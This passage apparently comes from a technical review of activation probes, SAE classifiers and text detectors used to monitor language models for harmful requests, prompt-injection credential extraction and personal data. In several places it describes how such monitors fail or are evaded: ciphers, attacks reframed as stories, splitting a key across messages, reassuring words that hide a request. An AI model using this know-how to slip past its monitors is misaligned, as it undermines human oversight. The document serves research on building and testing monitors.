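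Relying on one token makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If a harmless token crosses the threshold once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, a 100-token passage has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10,000-token report has a 63% chance. The threshold therefore has to suit the length of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) nevertheless describes probes that use the highest-scoring token, because a weighted average can dilute a short harmful passage in a long text.

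Mean pooling can do better when a concept runs through the whole text. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules for 17 concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic style, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Averaged over three models, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. *PoolBench* took the maximum separately for each number in the activation, so its result doesn't directly contradict the one for the highest token score.

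The maximum is also poorly suited to measuring how much of a text concerns a subject, because one sentence about bribery can produce the same maximum as ten. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this kind of measurement on artificial ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the subject. They calculated the rank correlation between each paragraph's score and its number of relevant sentences, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The mean-pooled probe reached 0.82 to 0.93. Probes using whichever pooling method was most accurate on single sentences reached 0.61 to 0.89, and the average of five RFM vectors reached 0.41 to 0.83.

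The study does not compare its whole-paragraph scores with the obvious alternative of classifying each sentence separately and counting the positives. One of its probes found 93% of environmental sentences and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If those errors were independent, counting its positives would give a correlation of roughly 0.96, higher than any whole-paragraph score. Real reports are harder to measure, since a single sentence can be partly about governance, and no ESG dataset yet has human ratings of how much a text concerns a subject.

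### Whether the apparent reason is the real one

An analyst who sees that "bribery" scored highest will naturally take it as the reason for the flag. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) tested explanations of this kind for detectors that look for workers misusing their access. These detectors are language models trained on mostly simulated logs of ordinary working days. A day gets a high score when the model predicts its log poorly. The explanation is a set of five sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on days of misuse than on other workers' days.

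The score partly reflected who the worker was, because each log contains profile fields as well as actions and both contributed to the score. When Angdembay counted only the errors in predicting actions, the AUROC for separating a worker's days of misuse from that worker's normal days rose from 0.684 to 0.851. The features chosen also depended on the comparison group. In a small dataset with five insiders, the features chosen at first were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse not used to select them, and all 14 came from two people.

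Angdembay then removed the five features from the activations. The model got worse at predicting actions on days of misuse, so it did use the features. But compared with a control edit, the removal worsened predictions even more on matched normal days. The features helped the model predict working days in general, which makes them a poor explanation of why the days of misuse stood out.

The control edit should resemble the removal as closely as possible while leaving the features in place, but there are several reasonable ways to measure resemblance, so the control is itself a source of doubt. Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to shift for the features' apparent effect to vanish. In 33 of 34 runs, a shift of at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Angdembay used knowledge of the result to choose the most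 damaging shifts, and random shifts of the same size usually left most of the effect intact. A routine robustness check would therefore miss the problem, so Angdembay recommends choosing the measure before seeing any results.

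## Harmful requests and legitimate work on the same subject

A security analyst who takes a malicious program apart uses much the same words as a criminal who wants to spread one. A detector of harmful requests must therefore do more than recognise the subject, or it will block people who defend against the harm. Probes do extremely well when the harmless requests are mostly about other subjects.

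### A direction for harmful intent

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 small open-weight models. The training data were 100 requests from AdvBench, a list of blunt demands for harmful help, and 100 everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The simplest method subtracts one average activation from the other:

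v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

The division gives v a length of 1. A new request with activation z gets the score v·z, which reached an average AUROC of 0.975. Adjusting the direction to rank the training examples better raised the average to 0.982, and the adjusted direction also worked on harmful requests from two other collections. Detection was almost unchanged in versions of the models that other developers had altered to prevent refusals, so the probe does not depend on the model's tendency to refuse.

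A classifier can separate these datasets by surface features alone. Every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, but the vocabulary still differs. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers on requests from the same two datasets, and they scored 0.976 to 0.987 when separating new AdvBench requests from the harmless prompts in XSTest.

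The direction also depends on how researchers extract the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods on the same chat-formatted requests. One took each activation dimension's highest value across the tokens, and the other used only the activation at the last token before the model's reply. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, yet each had an AUROC of about 0.99.

For example, suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ on average by (7, 1) under the first method and by (1, 7) under the second. The cosine between these directions is (7 + 7)/50 = 0.28, so they are 74 degrees apart. The first method's activations still differ by 14/√50, or about 2, along the second direction, compared with 7.1 along their own. If requests of the same kind vary by much less than 2, both directions separate the two groups. Removing the second direction from the first method's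 activations leaves a difference of 6.8, so a new probe trained on what remains would work almost as well.

Real activations behaved similarly. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and trained new probes, the AUROC for the highest-value method changed by at most 0.02, while the AUROC for the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40.

Each direction separates two sets of texts under one way of extracting activations, so it would be a mistake to call either "the" concept of harm. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions reflect one underlying representation or two. Two is plausible, because researchers compute the well-known refusal direction from the last token in the same way, so the harm direction computed from that token may partly reflect a coming refusal. The two directions are still related, because the angle between them falls outside the 85 to 95 degrees that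 almost always separate two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions.

A direction can also become much less effective after further training. In Gemma 3, post-training turned the direction by 73 degrees. The old direction then caught only 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted one.

### Seventy pairs on the same subjects

Schwarz tested whether such a probe can tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same subject. Schwarz trained mean-difference probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, and used another 100 of each to choose the layer and set a threshold that caught about 95% of the harmful requests. On new AdvBench requests and the harmless XSTest prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 and blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

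For the main test, called Twin-70, a language model drafted pairs of requests, with each request 20 to 38 words long. The two requests in a pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, content moderation or authorised defence. Schwarz reviewed two candidate pairs for each of the 70 places in the test, at first without knowing which request the model had written as the harmful one, and kept one pair. A request counted as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm, whatever words it contained. Schwarz withholds the requests because some contain dangerous instructions. As an example, the paper contrasts analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation with adapting it for unauthorised use.

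The unchanged probes' AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. With their thresholds also unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes still partly distinguished the two. But ranking requests correctly within each pair does not guarantee that a single threshold will work across pairs. Suppose that the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about fraud score 5 and 3. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request. Scores would follow this pattern if they depended heavily on the subject and only a little on the requested action.

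Schwarz calls it an "Entanglement Wall" when a probe does very well on broad data but much worse on matched pairs, and still makes many errors after the threshold is adjusted. With a threshold chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 23% to 33%. Three of the five models met all the criteria Schwarz set in advance, and the evidence from the two Qwen models was mixed.

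Other classifiers trained on the same broad data (logistic regression and two nonlinear methods) blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

### What better training data recover

The next table compares how detectors trained on different data perform on Twin-70. When a detector was trained on matched pairs, Schwarz tested it on different pairs. The error is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate, with a threshold chosen on other pairs.

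| Training data | Detector | AUROC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad harmful and harmless requests | TF-IDF on words or characters | 0.535–0.567 | 0.436–0.500 |
| Broad harmful and harmless requests | Mean-difference probe | 0.701–0.860 | 0.229–0.329 |
| Broad harmful and harmless requests | Logistic probe | 0.799–0.893 | 0.164–0.300 |
| Larger collection in 43 categories | Whitened mean-difference probe | 0.945–0.974 | 0.071–0.093 |
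| Matched pairs | Classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.908 | 0.200 |
| Matched pairs | TF-IDF on words or characters | 0.954–0.955 | 0.121–0.157 |
| Matched pairs | Logistic probe | 0.986–0.995 | 0.036–0.086 |

When both were trained on the broad data, the probes clearly outperformed the word-based classifiers, which fell almost to chance. The probes had therefore learned something besides vocabulary, but not enough to be used for deciding whom to block.

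Probes trained on matched pairs separated harmful requests from legitimate work almost completely. Without retraining, the logistic probes also reached 0.939 to 0.982 on two further sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations contained the necessary information, but probes could fit the broad training data largely without it.

The word-based classifiers also recovered most of it, because Schwarz's pairs share a topic but not all their words. Schwarz found that adding an activation readout's predictions to a text-based classifier did not improve the AUROC. The probes alone did score higher than the text classifiers alone, so it remains unclear how much the activations add once the training data are suitable.

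Unmatched requests can also be useful training data. The whitened probe learned from 4,082 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories. Whitening gives less weight to directions along which requests vary a lot within each group. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by (4, 1) on average, and the variances within each group are 16 and 0.25. The ordinary mean-difference method weights the two numbers 4 to 1. Whitening divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 4, so the second number counts more than the first. If the first number mostly reflects the subject of the request, this is a large improvement.

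With thresholds from that collection, the whitened probes caught 94% to 97% of the harmful Twin-70 requests and blocked 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they caught 81% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. Schwarz chose this method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so these figures may be optimistic. The new probes also used different training data, formatting and pooling, so the gain can't be credited to whitening alone. Still, the result suggests that the wall comes largely from how probes are trained rather than from a fixed limit of the activations.

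A language model that reads the requests is also good at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. As a check on the labels, Schwarz gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the definition of harm and all 900 requests, one at a time. Its answers matched the labels for 97% of the harmful requests and 91% of the harmless ones. On a set of 151 pairs, Qwen 2.5 32B picked the more harmful request in 98% of trials when it saw both. A probe on the same model's activations ranked only 87% of the pairs correctly, so the model could use a distinction that this probe largely missed.

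GPT-5.6 Sol rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form in only 72% of its assessments, and no second person checked the labels. Removing the pairs with disputed labels changed no AUROC by more than 0.023.

None of these detectors can distinguish an authorised tester from an intruder when both send the same text in the same context, because the activations are the same. To tell them apart, a provider needs evidence from outside the message, such as proof that the sender has permission to test the system.

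### Probes that react to a few words

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace many false alarms to single words. They studied probes that score a conversation while the model is still writing its answer. The training labels apply only to whole conversations, so the probe must learn which parts matter. Earlier methods combined the token scores so that the highest ones dominated. One such probe raised a false alarm when a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too close to the name of a real disease.

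To measure the problem, He and colleagues smoothed each token's score over the preceding tokens and used the result as a threshold. They calculated the share of harmful conversations whose scores never reached that threshold. A value of 0.4 at "Neo-Ebola" would mean that the score at this harmless word was higher than the peak score in 40% of the harmful conversations.

Their remedy changes how the probe combines scores. It first averages the token scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, it then uses the average of the K highest-scoring windows,

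z = (1/K) × the sum of the K highest window scores,

with K = 8. With K = 4 for a simpler example, a harmless conversation whose highest window scores are 6, −2, −2 and −2 gets an average of 0, while a harmful one with 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets 2. Taking only the maximum would have ranked the harmless conversation higher.

A second change penalises uneven scores in harmless training conversations. The penalty is a weighted variance,

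Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ,

where z̄ₜ is the score of the window ending at token t, pₜ gives more weight to high-scoring windows, and μ is the weighted average score. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, probably because a harmful request and its later elaboration can be far apart.

The new probe did much better than the earlier sliding-window probe on conversations about biological weapons. He et al. used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new probe scored 82.2% and the earlier one 65.4%. A language model fine-tuned to classify the text scored 82.4%. The new probe did better than the fine-tuned model on chemical weapons (76.3% to 66.4%) and worse on general high-stakes conversations (66.5% to 74.0%).

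The gain was smaller in a test of sensitivity to keywords. The test used 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, that contained terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main test, and the new probe's ordinary AUROC was only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than the earlier sliding-window probe's. The performance of the fine-tuned language model, which reads the text itself, fell about as much as that of the probes.

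Judging by the formula, one reason for the modest gain may be that neighbouring windows overlap. One word with an extreme score can raise the scores of up to 16 windows, which can include all eight of the highest. The penalty discourages such peaks but does not rule them out.

Another test showed that the probe depends on more than the characters in a text. He and colleagues encoded the messages with five ciphers, and the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. After they taught the model to understand the ciphers, the same probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 without retraining. However, a model that decodes a message also recovers its alarming words, so the probe may still rely on keywords.

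The new probe still raises false alarms on some harmless conversations, such as players' requests for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. Long discussions between experts are also difficult, because technical terms keep the scores high throughout and the method treats sustained high scores as strong evidence.

### Building probes for everyday use

The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* made similar mistakes. They were meant to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. One flagged a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not after the word "emergency" was removed. GPT-4o generated the training messages, and the researchers had already removed examples that a bag-of-words classifier could sort by telltale words.

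Reassuring words can hide a serious request. An attention probe calculates two numbers for each token: aᵢ, which sets the token's weight, and cᵢ, which measures the concept. Its score is

Σ exp(aᵢ)cᵢ / Σ exp(aᵢ).

In one message about a signal jammer, the concept score was highest at "jammer", but the probe gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes". For example, suppose "jammer" has a = 0 and c = 4, while "research" has a = 2 and c = −1. The weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, and the total is −0.4, so the probe classifies the message as low-stakes despite the high concept score at "jammer".

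These probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Running a probe took about a millionth of the computation needed to run a separate language model as a monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its results.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks in its Gemini assistant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training data that include harmless security requests resembling attacks, such as a question about how a past data breach worked. This should help with the problem Schwarz found, because the probe cannot succeed by recognising the subject alone.

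Long prompts were another difficulty. Some contained more than 900,000 tokens, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead trained on short prompts and changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | False alarms on harmless security requests | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
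|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe averaging all tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Chosen probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 |

The simpler probes, which average over the whole text, missed nearly all attacks in long prompts. The chosen probe caught almost all of them, raised no more false alarms on security requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Its main weakness was attacks rewritten as stories, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only half as many. Both language models date from 2025, so a current model would probably perform better.

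### When attacks are rare

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 1% raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 100 false ones per 10,000 messages, so only about one alarm in a hundred is true. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true.

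AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low false positive rates. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a text classifier with 9 billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.939 but a detection rate of only 30% at a 1% false positive rate. Small test sets also give imprecise estimates of these rates. Several of Schwarz's probes blocked none of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but with so few prompts the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

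The usual solution is a cascade, in which a probe checks every message and passes some of them to a language model. The Gemini system lets a message through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

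The high-stakes study instead sent the second detector the messages that the first had scored closest to the median, then averaged the two detectors' scores. When the second detector was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read 40% of the messages, the combination did as well as the Llama model alone reading all of them. But half of the test messages were high-stakes. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the median score belongs to a harmless message, so a cascade should send the second detector messages much closer to the top of the ranking.

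In the example above, a language model could instead check all 101 alarms. If it too caught 95% of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 0.9 true alarms and one false alarm would remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true.

The remaining false alarms would fall disproportionately on people doing legitimate security work. Suppose that these people send 100 of the 10,000 messages. At the rates in the table, the chosen Gemini probe would flag about 7 of their messages and 69 ordinary ones. The larger number of false alarms on ordinary messages helps to explain why the researchers gave these errors 25 times as much weight as those on security requests when setting the threshold. If Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every alarm, and its errors were independent of the probe's, an average of 0.9 false alarms on security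 work and 0.2 on ordinary messages would remain. People doing legitimate security work would therefore receive about four fifths of the remaining false alarms, despite sending only 1% of the messages.

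## Credentials and personal data

Surface detectors do best on credentials such as passwords and access keys, because many of these have a fixed format. Developers often leave credentials in code by mistake, and companies search for them with secret scanners, which rely mainly on regular expressions and a measure of randomness. An Amazon cloud access key, for example, can consist of "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters and digits, a string that ordinary text almost never contains. According to GitGuardian's *Secrets in source code*, such patterns raise few false alarms, but they miss unknown types of key and any credential without a distinct pattern.

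To find those, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. Its entropy, in bits per character, is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. In "password", the letter s has a share of 2/8 and the other six letters have 1/8 each, so

H = 6 × (1/8) × 3 + (2/8) × 2 = 2.75.

Each character in a string of 16 distinct characters makes up 1/16 of it, so the entropy is H = log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character. A threshold of 3.5 would flag this string but not "password".

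This formula uses only the frequency of each character, so "abcdefghijklmnop" also scores 4 bits. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so even a random eight-character password scores at most 3 bits and goes undetected. The best threshold also depends on the alphabet. Hexadecimal keys use 16 symbols and can't exceed 4 bits, while Base64 strings use 64 symbols and can reach 6. The open-source scanner *detect-secrets* therefore lets users adjust the limit for Base64 strings. A scanner that relies on entropy alone also flags many web addresses, file paths and database identifiers.

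Secret scanners usually combine regular expressions with entropy checks. One rule in GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* requires a variable name containing a word such as "secret" or "token", an assignment sign, and a high-entropy value of at least 16 characters. *Rare Not Random* describes a similar process, in which regular expressions find candidates, entropy filters them, and further rules discard strings that contain common English words. Entropy is still a weak filter for secrets without a known format, so the post explores a filter based on tokens, which uses the fact that tokenisers split random strings into more pieces than familiar words.

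None of these checks detects the password in "My password is my first dog's name and the year I was born". The message gives the password to anyone who knows the sender, but it contains no suspicious string. A sender can also split a 20-character key across four messages. Each five-character part is too short for the rule above and has an entropy of at most 2.3 bits.

An AI agent that edits code or sends email may need credentials such as passwords in its context, so finding them there often doesn't indicate a problem. Its operator would rather know whether the model is about to disclose them.

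### Looking for a leak before the reply

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested whether a model's activations can reveal an attempt to extract a credential before the model writes anything. They used four open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks came from four public collections of prompt injections, which are instructions planted to redirect a model. The harmless examples included ordinary requests to use tools.

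Chauhan and Revankar averaged activations from the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the credential and the request. The activation at the credential itself can't reflect a request that comes later.

They did this in the last quarter of the layers and measured how far each result lay from the average for harmless prompts:

d = √(Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²).

Here zᵢ is one number in the activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. Suppose two numbers both have a mean of 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 4. In the activation (3, 4), the first number is three standard deviations from its mean and the second is one, so the distance is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2. A small neural network, trained on labelled prompts, turned the distances from eight layers into a score.

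The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string search | The reply | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate string search | The reply | 0.80 | 11% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | The reply | 0.85 | 18% |
| Sentence embeddings | The reply | 0.90 | 9% |
| Probe | Activations before the reply | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The text detectors searched the model's replies, while the probe could use the prompt, so the probe's lead doesn't show that activations reveal more than words. If an attacker asks for the key in Base64, a string search won't find it in the reply, but the prompt may openly ask the model to encode a key. A classifier trained on the words of the prompts could use that request too, but the study doesn't include one. An AUROC of 0.998 is less impressive than it looks, because Schwarz's word-based classifiers did almost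 as well on unmatched requests.

A separate test did include an input filter of an unspecified kind. The filter caught 60% of attacks with a false positive rate of 15%, compared with 88% and 1.5% for the probe.

The distance measures how unusual a prompt is but not what makes it unusual, so a harmless prompt unlike those used for calibration could also score high. Chauhan and Revankar describe the figures as controlled laboratory results and warn that very high AUROCs need careful checking. Their probe distinguishes requests that seek a credential from those that don't, but it doesn't predict whether the model will comply.

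The system has two other parts, neither of which reads activations. One plants honeytokens, which are fake credentials with no legitimate use, and raises an alarm if one appears in a reply. If the context holds two real credentials and eight fake ones, and the detector misses 1% of leaked fakes, an attacker who takes one at random has a 79% chance (0.8 × 0.99) of being caught. An attacker who can tell which credentials are real can avoid triggering the alarm.

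Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless replies. With 99 replies and a tolerated false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new harmless reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with their scores, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee fails if the new replies differ systematically from the old ones.

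The other part keeps a running estimate of how much the replies have leaked. After each turn, a trained network compares how well the reply fits the real secret and 16 decoys. The estimate for one turn cannot exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so reaching the 10-bit limit takes at least three turns. Of 50 artificial conversations with slow leaks, this method caught 90%, while LlamaGuard, which judged each turn separately, caught 12%. The conversations this method missed ended before the total reached the limit.

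### How a sparse autoencoder works

Personal data vary more than access keys. Email addresses follow a pattern, but names and postal addresses often don't. One way to look for personal data is to break each activation into more specific parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of which are zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation as

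ĥ = b + Dz,

where b is a fixed offset and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common training objective:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features, with λ setting its weight.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no offset. The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 times the first direction plus 2.4 times the second, and also 3 times the third. If Ω adds up the feature values, the penalty is 4.2λ for the first solution and 3λ for the second, so training favours using the third feature alone.

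An encoder can find this solution by multiplying the activation by each direction, which gives 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and keeping only the largest value. SAEs that keep a fixed number of values are called TopK SAEs. Real SAEs are much larger than this example. After applying the method to a single-layer model, Anthropic (2024) scaled it up to a large language model.

To build a classifier, researchers run labelled texts through the model and the SAE encoder, then train on the feature values instead of the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected the features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on them. For example, a feature averaging 2.1 on messages with a phone number and 0.1 on others would rank above one averaging 5.0 and 4.5.

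An analyst may expose a shortcut by inspecting the chosen features. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers also found this difference with an ordinary probe by looking at which tokens it scored highest.

A feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. One that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn more generally that information can be present even when a feature for it is inactive, because an SAE can spread one concept over several features or represent some cases with a more specialised one.

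### Personal data in customer messages

The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses an SAE classifier to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, so it can filter that data out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built the classifier in 2025. They trained it on synthetic messages in English and Japanese to avoid using customers' real data.

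A copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE turns each activation at layer 12 into 32,768 feature values, and a classifier then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

On real messages, the SAE classifier found more of the personal data than probes on the raw activations, including attention probes. The gap was largest for the simpler probes, whose performance dropped much more between synthetic and real messages. The choice of classifier may have contributed to the gap, because the best versions of both used decision trees, which usually split on one number at a time. That suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept can be spread over thousands of numbers. But the researchers also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each type of input.

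A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that reads the text, tied with the SAE classifier when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address. It did better than the SAE classifier when covering half of the name or address was enough. Goodfire's case for the SAE depends more on flexibility, since adding a new category requires only another small classifier rather than another fine-tuned model.

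The largest gap was between the SAE classifier, with an F1 score of 96%, and the same Llama model simply prompted to find personal data, with 51%. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the activations hold information that prompting does not bring out. But the classifier had learned what to mark from labelled examples, as had the probes in the earlier comparisons with models' own answers. Without such training, larger language models performed about as well as the classifier, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Those two models are now more than a year old.

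The comparison does not include regular expressions, which would find many email addresses and phone numbers with very little computation. Separate results for names and addresses would show more clearly what the activations contribute.

A probe trained on synthetic data may also learn the generator's style. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, adding an equal number of AI-written spam emails to a few real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, the probes got worse.

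A similar problem can make a test too easy. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), researchers inserted a passage of personal data into half of their long documents and nothing into the rest. A probe on one averaged activation was right 72% of the time, while two probes that could pick out individual positions were right every time. Keeping track of positions clearly helps, but the perfect scores could come partly from detecting text that doesn't belong in the document.

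### When SAE features beat plain probes

Goodfire's result surprised its authors because earlier work had mostly found no such advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods did not help on average, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

The comparison depended heavily on pooling. When both methods used only the last token, SAE classifiers beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value across the text raised the figure to 19.6%. But when the researchers also improved the ordinary probes by combining tokens with attention pooling, it dropped to 8.7%.

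Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, obtained more favourable results at OpenAI. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features, 64 of them active per token. Classifiers using each feature's highest value across tokens beat plain probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. The classifiers did worse than the probes on the sentiment of film reviews when training data were scarce, probably because the last token already summarised the sentiment and the other tokens added noise.

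Taking the maximum helped only with SAE features, probably because a single number in a raw activation mixes many concepts, so its highest value has no clear meaning.

The advantage did not always hold on new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing tested transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations, for both harassment and violence. In two of these four cases, SAE classifiers generalised worse than plain probes that were equally accurate on familiar text.

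They preferred a method they call prompted probing, which adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probes the last token of the prompt. This worked best with few labels and generalised at least as well as plain probing in all four cases. But the model must process the text again, so they recommend SAE features when that takes too much compute. They did not test a fine-tuned text classifier, but report anecdotally that a much smaller one, trained on different and more plentiful data, did as well or slightly better on moderation.

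Goodfire suggests several reasons for its own result: a larger shift between training and use, a smaller SAE, labels on individual tokens, and the Japanese messages. Language seems to matter, since plain probes were better on English alone. This is hard to reconcile with the living-room feature that failed in French, but Goodfire had trained its SAE on both English and Japanese.

Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and concluded that weak baselines explain part of the disagreement over SAE classifiers, though differences in models, data and feature selection prevent a full explanation. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubts that comparing these classifiers with ordinary probes reveals much about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect decomposition into concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than probes.

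*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both methods can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In one test, the training examples combine concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test examples combine 1 with 3. Linear probes fail when the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, because the concepts' directions then overlap. A detector trained on messages that contain a name and a phone number, or a phone number and an address, might similarly do worse on messages that contain a name and an address.

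### Personal facts that nobody stated

A message can reveal personal facts without stating them. For example, "I live five minutes from the Little Mermaid statue" implies that the sender lives in Copenhagen. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that tools for removing city names and other explicit details are not very effective against such clues.

Some probes seem to read unstated facts about users, but a classifier given only the text can be nearly as accurate. In an influential study, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave a classifier only the words and short word sequences from the same conversations, and it reached 0.92 to 0.98.

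Garg proposes measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe uses:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a simple text baseline, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. U is the probe's lead over the floor as a fraction of the gap between floor and ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, a probe accuracy of 0.96 gives U = 0.2 if the floor is 0.95, but would give 0.9 if the floor were 0.60. For the user probes, the statistical uncertainty in the floor was larger than any lead over it. The conversations came from role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so we can't tell from them whether the model would infer it from subtler clues.

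### Recognising a secret and keeping it

Detecting personal data in a text is different from detecting that a model represents the data as private. The same fact can be private in one setting and not in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, given who receives it and on what terms.

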